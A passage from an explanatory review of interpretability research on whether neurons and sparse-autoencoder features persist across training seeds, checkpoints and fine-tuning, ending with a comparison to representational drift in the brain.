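Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that networks must share axes under certain conditions. For example, one network might have two neurons that compute ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(*y*). Each neuron's output bends where its input crosses zero, at *x* = 0 for one and *y* = 0 for the other. If a second network rotates the inputs by 45 degrees before applying its ReLUs, its outputs bend along the diagonals instead. A linear map can stretch or tilt the outputs but cannot move the bends. So if a linear map relates the two networks' neuron inputs in each of two successive layers, the neurons' outputs in the first of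 those layers must bend in the same places.

This applies only to neurons whose bends occur on the task's inputs and affect the next layer. If *m* is the smallest number of such neurons with which a network can solve the task, and *d* is the number of neurons in the layer, then

share of matching neurons ≥ *m*/*d*.

If the task requires 60 neurons and the layer has 100, at least 60% must match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that in minimal networks, which have no redundant neurons, a linear match at the final layer almost always forces matches in the earlier layers.

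This seems hard to reconcile with GPT-2, where few neurons have close counterparts. One likely explanation is that real networks are not minimal. Gurnee and colleagues often found several neurons with nearly the same response in a single model, and Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that researchers still need to test the minimality assumption. GPT-2 models trained from different seeds may also not match closely enough, since the guarantee weakens as the linear match gets worse.

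The answer also depends on which part of the network researchers examine. In GPT-2 and similar models, each layer has hidden neurons in one part and a mechanism called attention in another. Both add their results to a running total, the *residual stream*. The theory predicts that networks trained from different seeds will share axes for the hidden neurons and components within attention, but only a subspace for the residual stream.

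*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines when each neuron should represent one underlying variable of the data. One sufficient set of conditions is that the network has as many neurons as variables, activity cannot be negative, and the network uses as little activity as possible. Two training runs would then differ only in the order and scale of their neurons. In simulations with ten seeds, networks restricted to non-negative activity gradually approached one variable per neuron if the variables were sparse, meaning that few were large at once. Unrestricted networks kept mixing the variables.

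A network with fewer neurons than variables cannot give each variable its own neuron. Zhou and Klindt prove that the variables may still be recoverable if they are sparse enough and remain distinguishable in the network's activity. They suggest that this is why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work. If SAEs recovered the same underlying variables every time, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same latents.

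### Retraining only the autoencoder

A latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. When two SAEs are trained on the same model, researchers can compare these vectors directly using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. This would not work if the model had also changed, because its activations would have different axes.

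Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, first trained two SAEs on a layer of hidden neurons in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers paired the latents one to one between the SAEs, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Vectors that similar are at most about 45 degrees apart, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

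Only 42% of the latents were shared. In the largest model tested, Meta's Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many unshared latents are still easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose used a language model to write an explanation of each latent, then tested how well the explanation predicted which texts would activate it. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. An accurate explanation of a latent therefore doesn't mean that another training run would produce the same latent.

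The share of matching latents fell as the researchers increased the size of the dictionary or the number of latents active at once, and rose with longer training. *TopK* SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents for each input, were less consistent than an older type that applies a ReLU and penalises total activity (an L1 penalty). Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which more than 90% of the latents in SAEs of the older type recurred across seeds on GPT-2, although with smaller dictionaries.

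Agreement between SAEs is evidence about the model only if the training runs are independent. Another group found that SAE latents matched well between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned that those SAEs had all started from the same seed, which may have caused part of the agreement.

### How often does a particular latent return?

Comparing two SAEs cannot distinguish a latent that nearly always appears from one that happened to appear in both. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. The SAEs were trained on the same data and differed only in their initial weights.

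Gerasimov and colleagues chose one SAE as a reference and estimated a *reappearance probability* for each latent *i* in it:

*p*ᵢ = number of other SAEs with a match for latent *i* / 95.

Two latents match if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A latent with a match in 76 of the other 95 SAEs, for example, has a reappearance probability of 0.8. The average was about 0.75, but many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The researchers called latents with a probability of 0.95 or more *stable* and those with 0.05 or less *unstable*. Stable latents made up 45 to 52% of the total and unstable ones 8 to 10%, because the paper gives slightly different figures for what appears to be the same setting.

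Unstable latents tended to respond to the surface form of text, such as words beginning with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

To test how much stable and unstable latents mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of each from the SAE's reconstruction of GPT-2's activity. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and GPT-2's predictions changed little when the reconstruction replaced the real activity. Removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more harm. But averages over ordinary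 text can hide a large effect on a few tokens, so an unstable latent could still matter for some rare behaviour.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Very few latents reappeared across seeds, but automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a problem that the interpretability score missed.

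### Can 30% and 75% both be right?

Averaging the reappearance probability over all latents gives the average share that have a match in another SAE. The 75% from GPT-2 is therefore the same kind of measurement as the 30% from Llama, but the experiments differ in several ways:

- **Model:** Llama 3 8B is far larger than the GPT-2 model.
- **Dictionary:** The Llama SAEs had eight times as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries.
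- **Matching rule:** Paulo and Belrose required the encoder and decoder vectors to match and to agree on the partner, while Gerasimov and colleagues used only the decoder vectors.

Llama's size and larger dictionary cannot explain the whole difference. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, nearly the same model and dictionary size for which Paulo and Belrose reported 42%. At the three layers they tested, 53 to 57% of the latents were stable. Since stable latents recur in at least 95% of the other SAEs, two SAEs must share at least half their latents on average by this measure. The remaining gap could come from the stricter rule or from other differences, such as analysing the residual stream.

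Requiring one-to-one partners is probably not the reason, because both groups found that it made little difference. Requiring the encoder vectors to match as well can only lower the share, but neither paper shows by how much.

The effect of dictionary size also depends on the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the number of latents, the unstable share fell from 8% to 5% at layer 7 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at the same layer of Pythia-160M. A statement such as "75% of SAE latents are reproducible" therefore needs to specify the model, layer, SAE and matching rule.

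### Different axes for the same plane

Two SAEs can have no matching latents and still describe the same part of the model's activity. Suppose that some of a model's activations lie in a plane, and that each SAE describes the plane with three decoder vectors spaced 120 degrees apart. The second SAE's vectors are rotated by 60 degrees relative to the first's:

- SAE 1: A1 = (1, 0), A2 = (−0.5, 0.87), A3 = (−0.5, −0.87).
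- SAE 2: B1 = (0.5, 0.87), B2 = (−1, 0), B3 = (0.5, −0.87).

Latents cannot have negative activity, so two vectors could not reach every point in the plane, and three are necessary. Each dictionary can reproduce any activation in the plane using at most two latents at a time.

| Activation | Sum in SAE 1 | Sum in SAE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A1 | B1 + B3 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | A1 + A2 | B1 |
| (1.5, 0.87) | 2 × A1 + A2 | 2 × B1 + B3 |

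The nearest vectors in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, no latent has a match. A researcher who labelled A1 would find no single equivalent in SAE 2, where B1 and B3 together do the same work. (The example ignores errors that a real encoder would make in choosing how active each latent should be.)

Training favours neither dictionary if activations occur equally often in every direction. When most activations lie along A1, A2 or A3, the first dictionary is better because it usually needs only one latent to represent an activation. An SAE can therefore recover the same axes every time only if activations are concentrated along those axes.

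Gerasimov and colleagues tested a similar idea with artificial data generated from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty directions were spread through the space, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds nearly always recovered the eighty. Latents for the twenty had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the part of the space these latents covered was more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

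The unstable latents in GPT-2 show a related pattern. The main directions they span in one SAE also account well for the unstable latents in another. A classifier that separated unstable latents from the rest in one SAE worked almost as well on the others. But these latents are less tightly confined than the twenty in the artificial data. Their effective number of dimensions was about 59 to 65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some unstable latents may have other causes.

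### Making latents more reproducible

A simple approach is to choose a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2. In the table, explained variance is the share of variation in the model's activity that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE type | Latents active at once | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
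| HierarchicalTopK, which must work with several numbers of active latents | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The more stable types generally reconstruct the model's activity less accurately, though not always. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents and a TopK SAE with 80 both explained 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of the JumpReLU latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% of the TopK latents. Longer training reduces the unstable share only up to a point. In the main TopK setting, it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

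Other methods restrict which dictionaries an SAE can learn. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a method by Fel and colleagues that ties each latent to typical examples from the data. It made SAEs for image models more stable, but Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions with it on text. Another method makes the SAE reconstruct the activity from successively larger groups of latents in a fixed order, which gives each latent a more definite place in that order. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to directions in which the model's activity varies little. This could reduce instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

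Their own method pools the latents from independently trained SAEs, removes near-duplicates and keeps the 16,384 most likely to reappear. It then uses these latents as the starting point for a new SAE, which is trained briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its automatic explanations scored slightly higher on average (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two other benchmarks.

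The brief training made some of the selected latents less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction, so removing all of them might lose useful information. Pooling also requires training several SAEs, and its result applies only to the model they analyse.

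## Do features stay on the same units as training goes on?

Within a single training run, a hidden neuron keeps its place in the network from one checkpoint to the next, so researchers can test whether the same neuron still responds to the same thing. Wilam (2026) did this for 169 pieces of Python grammar in *Representational drift in a code model*. The neurons that responded most to each piece kept changing throughout the recorded training, long after the model had learned to predict the grammar. Other studies have found neurons or features that persist, but they tracked different things or compared checkpoints at different intervals.

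### Which neurons carry a piece of grammar?

OpenCoder-1.5B is a language model for code. Wilam analysed 35 checkpoints from its training, the first after 4.19 billion tokens and the last after 2.03 trillion. The learning rate was constant over this period, so it can't explain any change in the speed of drift.

Wilam calls each piece of grammar, such as the keyword `for`, the function `len` or the list comprehension, a *construct*. For each one, Wilam gave the model 720 prompts in which the construct plays its grammatical role and 720 in which the same token appears elsewhere, such as in a comment. To separate a neuron's response to the grammar from its response to the word itself, Wilam subtracted its average activation on the second group from its average on the first. Wilam then scaled this difference by how much the neuron's activation normally varies and ranked all 147,456 hidden neurons.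 The top 5%, or 7,373 neurons, are the construct's *carrier set*.

A neuron's measured response depends partly on the variable names and surrounding code that happen to be in the prompts. Two measurements can therefore give different carrier sets even if the model has not changed. To find out how different, Wilam drew every set of prompts twice, with the same central examples but different surroundings. At any one checkpoint, the two versions typically gave carrier sets with 84% of their neurons in common, whereas two random sets would share 5%. The other 16% is the noise level, and Wilam counts only turnover above it as change:

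change = share of carriers that have left the set − share that differs between duplicate measurements.

The duplicates use the same eight central examples for each construct, so the 16% doesn't measure how much the carrier set depends on those examples. Other examples of a `for` loop might give a somewhat different set.

### Behaviour settles, but the carrier set does not

To measure behaviour, Wilam used positions in the code where the grammar dictates or strongly limits the next token. After `for x in y`, for example, Python requires a colon. Only 16 of the 169 constructs have positions like this. The model's loss at such a position is

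loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token),

measured in *nats*, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. A model that gives the colon a probability of 91% has a loss of about 0.09 nats, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69.

The loss stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, about 4% of the way through the recorded training. Wilam followed 24 series of losses, because some constructs have more than one suitable position. Over the rest of training, 20 of these stayed flat, four rose and none fell, though 14 rose under the strictest definition of "flat" that Wilam tried. The model kept improving on its training data as a whole, so it was still learning other things.

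Wilam then removed each construct's current carriers and compared the rise in loss with the rise from removing random sets of the same size.

| | 4.19 billion tokens | 84 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median extra loss from removing the current carriers, in nats | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Constructs whose carriers mattered more than every one of 320 random sets | 2 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

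An extra loss of 0.40 nats means the model gives the correct token about two thirds of the probability it gives after losing a random set. Wilam concludes that the model relies increasingly on the current carriers throughout training. The evidence is stronger for the early increase than for the later one, because the intervals at 84 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens overlap widely and the number of constructs in the bottom row doesn't change. The effect also varies a lot between constructs, reaching 5.95 nats for `try`.

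The carrier sets of all 169 constructs kept changing throughout training. Early on, checkpoints only 1,000 steps apart differed by 54% of the set beyond noise, and by 84 billion tokens this had fallen to 19%. From then on, Wilam could compare only checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart. The change over that interval fell from 40% at 84 billion tokens to 30% near the end of training, which was still about twice the noise level.

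A rule for finding such dates might miss them, so Wilam tested it by adding artificial settling to the measured curves. The rule detected at least 99% of abrupt cases at any date from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It also detected at least 99% of gradual cases that began by 500 billion, but none at 1 trillion or later. The carrier sets might therefore have begun to stabilize gradually in the second half of training, which would be consistent with the continued slowing.

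The 5% cut-off does not explain the turnover. About a third of the neurons that left a set were still in the top 10%, but Wilam got the same result with the top 1%, several other thresholds, and a measure that uses every neuron's response without a threshold.

### What happens to the old carriers?

If neurons that leave the carrier set keep their old function, the mechanism may be unchanged even though the set has changed. Wilam tested this by removing the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens from the final model, where 14% of them were still carriers. Removing them raised the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42. This was 0.28 nats less than the effect of removing the current carriers, a statistically reliable difference.

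Wilam concludes that whichever neurons are in the current set carry the function, and the comparison with that set supports this. But the test covered only 14 constructs, and in four of them removing the old carriers did more harm than removing any of the random sets. Some old carriers may therefore still contribute.

Information about the constructs remained easy to recover. A linear decoder identified them from the model's activations with a median accuracy of 99.8 to 99.9% at the three trained checkpoints where Wilam reports it. Wilam describes this as a stable "readout". The information and the model's output did stay stable, but how later layers use the carriers may well have changed, since the weights kept changing.

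Many neurons that left a carrier set later returned. Wilam counted about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, and in 57% of them the neuron came back to the same construct's set, after a median absence of 10,000 steps. Of the comparison neurons that were outside the set at the same time, 17% entered it. Some difference is expected, because a recent carrier probably responds more strongly to the construct than a typical outsider. Small fluctuations around the threshold can't account for most of the returns. In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's response had fallen by more than the difference between duplicate measurements, and these neurons were still over three times as likely as the comparison neurons to enter the set.

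The carrier set as a whole never returned to an earlier state. For 167 of the 169 constructs, each checkpoint's set was most similar to that of an adjacent checkpoint. Wilam interprets the results to mean that each construct has a lasting pool of neurons able to carry it, and that the carrier set at any moment is a changing sample from this pool.

At least part of the change had a consistent direction, as the carriers came to depend more on grammatical role and less on the particular token. OpenCoder has one token for an unindented `for` at the start of a line and another for an indented `for`, although both do the same job. The carrier sets for these two tokens had 44% of the overlap that noise would allow at the first checkpoint and 59% at the last. Overlap rose for all twelve constructs with paired tokens like these. This shift looks like continued learning, even though the loss at the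 measured positions had stopped falling.

### Do common constructs drift more slowly?

Wilam set out nine predictions before analysing the checkpoints. One came from Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's theory of drift through noisy gradient descent. If the theory applies here, carriers of common constructs should change more slowly than carriers of rare ones.

More common constructs did not keep a larger share of their carriers from one checkpoint to the next. Wilam correlated how common a construct is with the share of its carriers that remained at the next checkpoint, and repeated this at 19 early checkpoints. The median correlation was −0.07, while the theory predicts a positive one. Later checkpoints gave −0.03. A pilot with 30 constructs had found a correlation of 0.54, but this disappeared when Wilam used 162 constructs. OpenCoder's training data is not public, so the frequencies came from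 a separate collection of about 253,000 Python files.

This refutes the prediction as Wilam stated it but is weaker evidence against the theory. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's formula for a two-layer linear network, a stimulus shown on 1% of training steps drifts only about 1% more slowly than the rest. Most Python constructs probably make up a small share of the model's training data, so the predicted difference could be too small to detect.

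The drift kept slowing while the learning rate stayed the same, which is a stronger objection to simple random wandering. Wilam also measured how far the weights moved in one of the 24 layers. If every step had size *η* and a random direction, *D* steps would typically move a weight by *η*√*D*. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 65% of that distance early in training but only 30% late, so successive steps increasingly cancelled out. Wilam thinks that noise moves the network among equivalent solutions within a region that gradually narrows, but has no explanation for the narrowing.

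New learning could also push carriers out of their sets, but the evidence for this is weak. Constructs had only slightly higher turnover when the carriers of other constructs were growing in number (a correlation of 0.09). The effect of the learning rate is unknown. Drift slowed for all 169 constructs when the developers lowered the rate in a separate branch of the training run, but they changed the mix of training data at the same time.

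The study is a single-author preprint about one training run of one model, and its claims about behaviour and reliance rest on 16 constructs. The prompts are artificial Python, although OpenCoder learned from code in 607 languages. After seeing the data, Wilam corrected the rule for dating when a set settles and designed the analysis of returning neurons. This study alone can't show whether the same pattern would appear in other models or with natural language.

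### Facts and grammar in other models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, found even faster turnover in the neurons that OLMo-7B uses to recall facts. They gave the model 906 prompts such as "The capital of France is the city of" and scored each hidden neuron by how much its output raised the probability of the right answer. They measured the overlap between the top 1% of neurons at consecutive checkpoints as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. It peaked at 10.2% after about 70,000 steps and fell to 4.9% by 600,000. By Wilam's measure, about 19% and then 9% of the top neurons remained from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 49% of the carriers in OpenCoder between two late checkpoints about 91,000 steps apart.

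The neurons that changed so quickly were also important. Removing the top 1% of them reduced OLMo-7B's accuracy on the facts by about 96%. But as Wilam points out, the earlier studies had no duplicate measurement to show how much turnover comes from noise. Wang and colleagues' later checkpoints also appear to be further apart than their early ones, which could explain part of the fall from 10.2% to 4.9%.

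Wang and colleagues got a different result with OLMoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks called experts. The overlap rose to 44.2% by 1.2 million steps, which means about 61% of the top neurons remained. The two models also had different training data, so architecture may not fully explain the different results.

OLMoE's neurons still change substantially during training. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked the neurons within each expert and found a median correlation of 0.94 between adjacent checkpoints, but only 0.337 between the first and last. How stable the neurons appear therefore depends on how far apart the compared checkpoints are.

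Whole layers can look more stable than the neurons in them. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) also examined factual knowledge in OLMo-7B, but it tracked *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and whole layers of hidden neurons. Some heads seemed to take on new roles during training, while the layers of hidden neurons may have been more stable. This is compatible with rapid turnover inside a layer, because a layer can keep doing the same job while its neurons exchange roles.

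However, a small group of neurons can persist. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". Pythia-1B was 99.0% accurate after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 94.8% accurate at the end.

Yao and colleagues ranked the hidden neurons by how much they supported the correct verb when the model read the subject. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activity with an average had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb, and copying in the group's activity from a sentence with "keys" had to shift the model at least halfway towards "are".

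At step 8,000 this took 42 neurons, and at step 18,000 it took 21. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 of them were still in the group at the end of training. Most of ten smaller Pythia models trained from different seeds showed similar persistence. In two of those models, the number of neurons needed rose sharply at the points where training had temporarily gone wrong.

The attention heads did change. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 first carried the information from the subject to the verb, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become more important. None of the models had the same three leading heads at the end as at step 2,000. As the leading head changed in Pythia-1B, neurons that had fed the old one increasingly fed the new one. So a label such as "detects plural subjects" could remain correct for a neuron even as its activity reached the output by a different route. Yao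 and colleagues cite *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), an earlier study of Pythia that found that the algorithm stayed stable while its components changed.

The persistence of these neurons does not contradict Wilam's result, because a stable core of 20 neurons would make up only 0.3% of a carrier set of 7,373, and the rest of the set could still change completely. But in OpenCoder, a stable core would belong to both the old and the current carrier set, so removing either set would remove the core. Removing the old set did less harm than removing the current one, so if the Python constructs have such a core, it doesn't seem to carry most of their function.

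### Neurons with counterparts in other models

Nandan and colleagues tracked universal neurons, those with a close match in a GPT-2 model trained from another seed, across checkpoints at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers the figure was above 90%. Neurons in the middle layers were less stable. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7% over the same period.

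These figures cover only universal neurons, which are a small and unusual group. Many of them detect a single word or letter, and detecting a common word is likely to stay useful throughout training. The other 94 to 95% of neurons could have changed much more.

The test is also indirect, because a neuron stays universal if it has a close match in another model at the later checkpoint, even if that match isn't the same neuron as before. In principle, a neuron could switch from responding to one common word to responding to another and still count as persistent. Such a switch is probably rare, but ruling it out would require comparing the neuron's activations on the same text at both checkpoints.

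### Following features instead of neurons

A feature can survive even if it moves to different neurons. To follow features, researchers use a *crosscoder*, a version of the sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint would be harder to interpret, because even two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint find partly different latents. A crosscoder has one list of latents for all the checkpoints, but each latent has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. The activity at checkpoint *c* is approximately

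activity at *c* = *f*₁*d*₁(*c*) + *f*₂*d*₂(*c*) + … + a constant for that checkpoint,

where *f*₁ is how active latent 1 is on the current text and *d*₁(*c*) is its decoder vector at *c*. If the vector's length is close to zero, the feature is absent at that checkpoint. If the vector turns, the model represents the feature in a different direction.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In the smaller model, most features that emerged during training were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. The features mainly began to form around step 1,000, and only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from that point or later. A feature that formed then and was present in more than 60% of the checkpoints therefore lasted for nearly all of the remaining training.

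The directions of these features were less stable. Around step 1,000, most of them turned sharply, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. After that they rotated slowly, and at the end of training they were still clearly similar to their directions just after the turn. We would expect a persistent feature's direction to keep rotating if the units carrying it gradually changed. However, Ge and colleagues measured the overall activity at one layer, while Wilam measured hidden neurons.

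The crosscoder's design also favours persistence. Each latent's activity on a given text is the same for every checkpoint, so its tuning can't change. If the model's response shifted from one meaning to a related one, the crosscoder would have to represent the shift as one latent fading and another growing, or approximate both meanings with a single latent. Ge and colleagues report that their latents had consistent interpretations, which is evidence against serious mixing. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which uses a related method, a feature can keep its number in the dictionary while its direction, its strength and the tokens that activate it all change, so the same number doesn't guarantee the same meaning.

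Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also measured whether the model uses a feature. They estimated how much removing each latent would harm the choice of a verb that agrees with its subject, then calculated

share for checkpoint *c* = effect at *c* / sum of the effects at all the checkpoints compared.

For example, a latent with effects of 3, 1 and 0 at three checkpoints has shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. In Pythia-1B, the researchers compared checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The model's accuracy on these sentences levelled off at about 4 billion tokens.

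Many of the most important features were shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered almost exclusively at one of them. For example, a preposition detector had a share of 0.99 at the last checkpoint. Features for particular word fragments generally faded, while features for broader grammatical categories grew stronger. This resembles the shift from token to role in OpenCoder and is further evidence that a model can reorganise how it does a task after its score stops improving.

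### How the choice of interval affects the result

Bayazit and colleagues warn that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose. With only three, they can't tell whether a feature that mattered at 1 and 286 billion tokens also mattered throughout the gap between 4 and 286 billion. The same problem affects Wilam's returning neurons. A neuron that leaves a set and returns 10,000 steps later appears to change if checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, but may appear constant if they are 50,000 steps apart.

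Uneven spacing between the compared checkpoints can make a set of carriers appear to settle. Wilam's original rule compared each checkpoint with one that had between 1.25 and 2 times as many training tokens. Near the end of training, only the closest comparisons were possible, because the others required checkpoints beyond the last one. Closer checkpoints share more carriers, so twelve constructs seemed to settle at the same point, 1.527 trillion tokens. The apparent settling disappeared when Wilam required checkpoints at different distances to agree.

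Researchers also can't calculate the change over short intervals by dividing the change over a long one. If 35% of a set changes over 70,000 steps, it doesn't follow that 0.5% changes every 1,000 steps, because some neurons leave the set and return in between. An earlier draft by Wilam made this mistake and described the rate of change as roughly constant when it was falling.

The table shows what each study followed and over what interval.

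| Study | What it followed | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilam | The 5% of neurons that respond most to a Python construct | 20,000 to 30,000 steps, late in training | 30% replaced, beyond noise |
| Wang and colleagues, OLMo-7B | The 1% of neurons that contribute most to recalling facts | Consecutive checkpoints, tens of thousands of steps apart | About 80 to 90% replaced, with no correction for noise |
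| Yao and colleagues | The few dozen neurons behind half of a grammatical preference | Step 18,000 to step 143,000 | 18 of 21 remained, but the leading attention heads had changed |
| Nandan and colleagues | Neurons with a close match in another model | 100,000 steps | Over 80% still had a close match |
| Ge and colleagues | Crosscoder features | 32 checkpoints over the whole of training | Most persisted while their directions rotated |
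| Bayazit and colleagues | Crosscoder features that affect verb agreement | Three checkpoints | Some persisted and others appeared or faded |

The length of the interval alone can't explain these differences, since Nandan and colleagues found high persistence over some of the longest gaps. Which neurons the researchers selected seems to matter more. Broad sets of neurons that respond to or support a function change a great deal, whereas small groups with a strong effect or a very specific response can last. This comparison mixes different models and tasks, so a fair test would apply several of these measures to the same checkpoints of one model.

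### Do labels survive fine-tuning?

After pretraining, developers usually *fine-tune* a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it follow instructions, for example. Researchers often keep using an SAE trained on the base model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to study fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning changes what activates a latent, a label from the base model could be wrong for the fine-tuned one.

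Recent tests suggest that base-model SAEs usually still work reasonably well. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base SAEs for Google's Gemma with versions that had received extra training on chat data. The chat model predicted text about equally well when either kind of SAE's reconstruction replaced its activity. But the base SAE reconstructed the direction associated with refusing a request less accurately. Its cosine similarity with the true direction was 0.86 (an error of about 31 degrees), compared with 0.98 (about 11 degrees) for the chat SAE.

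*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar test on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words across a text instead of writing from left to right. At five of the six layers tested, an SAE trained on the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned model as one trained on the tuned model itself, but at the deepest layer it did not. A label from near the end of the network may therefore be less reliable after fine-tuning than one from the middle, although this evidence comes from only one model.

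These tests measure how well an SAE reconstructs activity, not whether its labels are correct. An SAE could reconstruct activity well overall even if some of its latents now respond to different texts. Labels could also fail for a few especially important latents, such as those for refusal, with little effect on average reconstruction.

A change in a latent's activity is also hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps SAEs for Gemma 3 1B fixed while fine-tuning the model on four separate tasks. The researchers correctly argue that any change in the latents' activity must come from the model, since the SAEs stay the same. But the model may now represent the concept less strongly, or just as strongly in a slightly different direction.

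If fine-tuning rotates a concept's direction by 31 degrees, a latent still aligned with the old direction receives only 86% of its original input. If its activation threshold is 90% of the original, the latent no longer activates, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has lost the concept.

A crosscoder trained on both versions of a model can track how a feature's direction changes, but it can also make an existing feature look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines latents that seem to exist only in the chat model. Some are artefacts of how the crosscoder is trained, and the base model represents the same information with a different combination of latents. The paper therefore tests whether a rescaled version of the latent's chat-model direction helps to reconstruct the base model's activity, in which case the feature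 was probably not new.

A researcher could check a label directly by collecting the texts that most activate a latent or hidden neuron in the fine-tuned model and scoring the base model's explanation against them. Comparing this score with the original would show how much accuracy the label had lost. Repeating the measurement on the base model with different texts would provide a noise level, as Wilam's duplicate prompts did for the carrier sets.

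## How far are differences between seeds and checkpoints like drift in the brain?

In all these experiments, researchers identify a unit by its response, then measure again and find a different unit or a different response. The interpretation depends on what changed between the measurements, which differs across the four comparisons in the table.

| Comparison | What varies | What stays fixed | Does learning continue? | What changes |
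|---|---|---|---|---|
| One brain at two times | Time, and everything the animal experiences in between | The animal, the task and the measured behaviour | Yes | The neurons' responses |
| Two checkpoints of one network | The amount of training | The architecture, each hidden neuron's place in it and the test inputs | Yes, until training stops | The hidden neurons' responses |
| Two networks from different seeds | The initial weights and usually the data order | The architecture, training data and training method | No, because researchers compare the networks at the same stage of training | The hidden neurons themselves, which belong to different networks |
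| Two SAEs retrained on one network | The SAE's initial weights | The network and its activity | Only in the SAE | Only the description: the latents differ but the hidden neurons do not |

Differences between checkpoints are more like drift than differences between seeds are, because researchers can compare the same unit at two times. They can measure how much it changes per day in the brain or per thousand training steps in a model, and whether the changes accumulate. Seeds aren't separated by time or training steps, so the differences between them have no rate.

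Retraining an SAE is most like analysing the same neural recording twice, for example with two different thresholds for what counts as a place field. Neither changes the units, so the low rates at which some SAE latents reappear are not evidence that anything in the language model drifts.

### The counterpart of a seed is another animal

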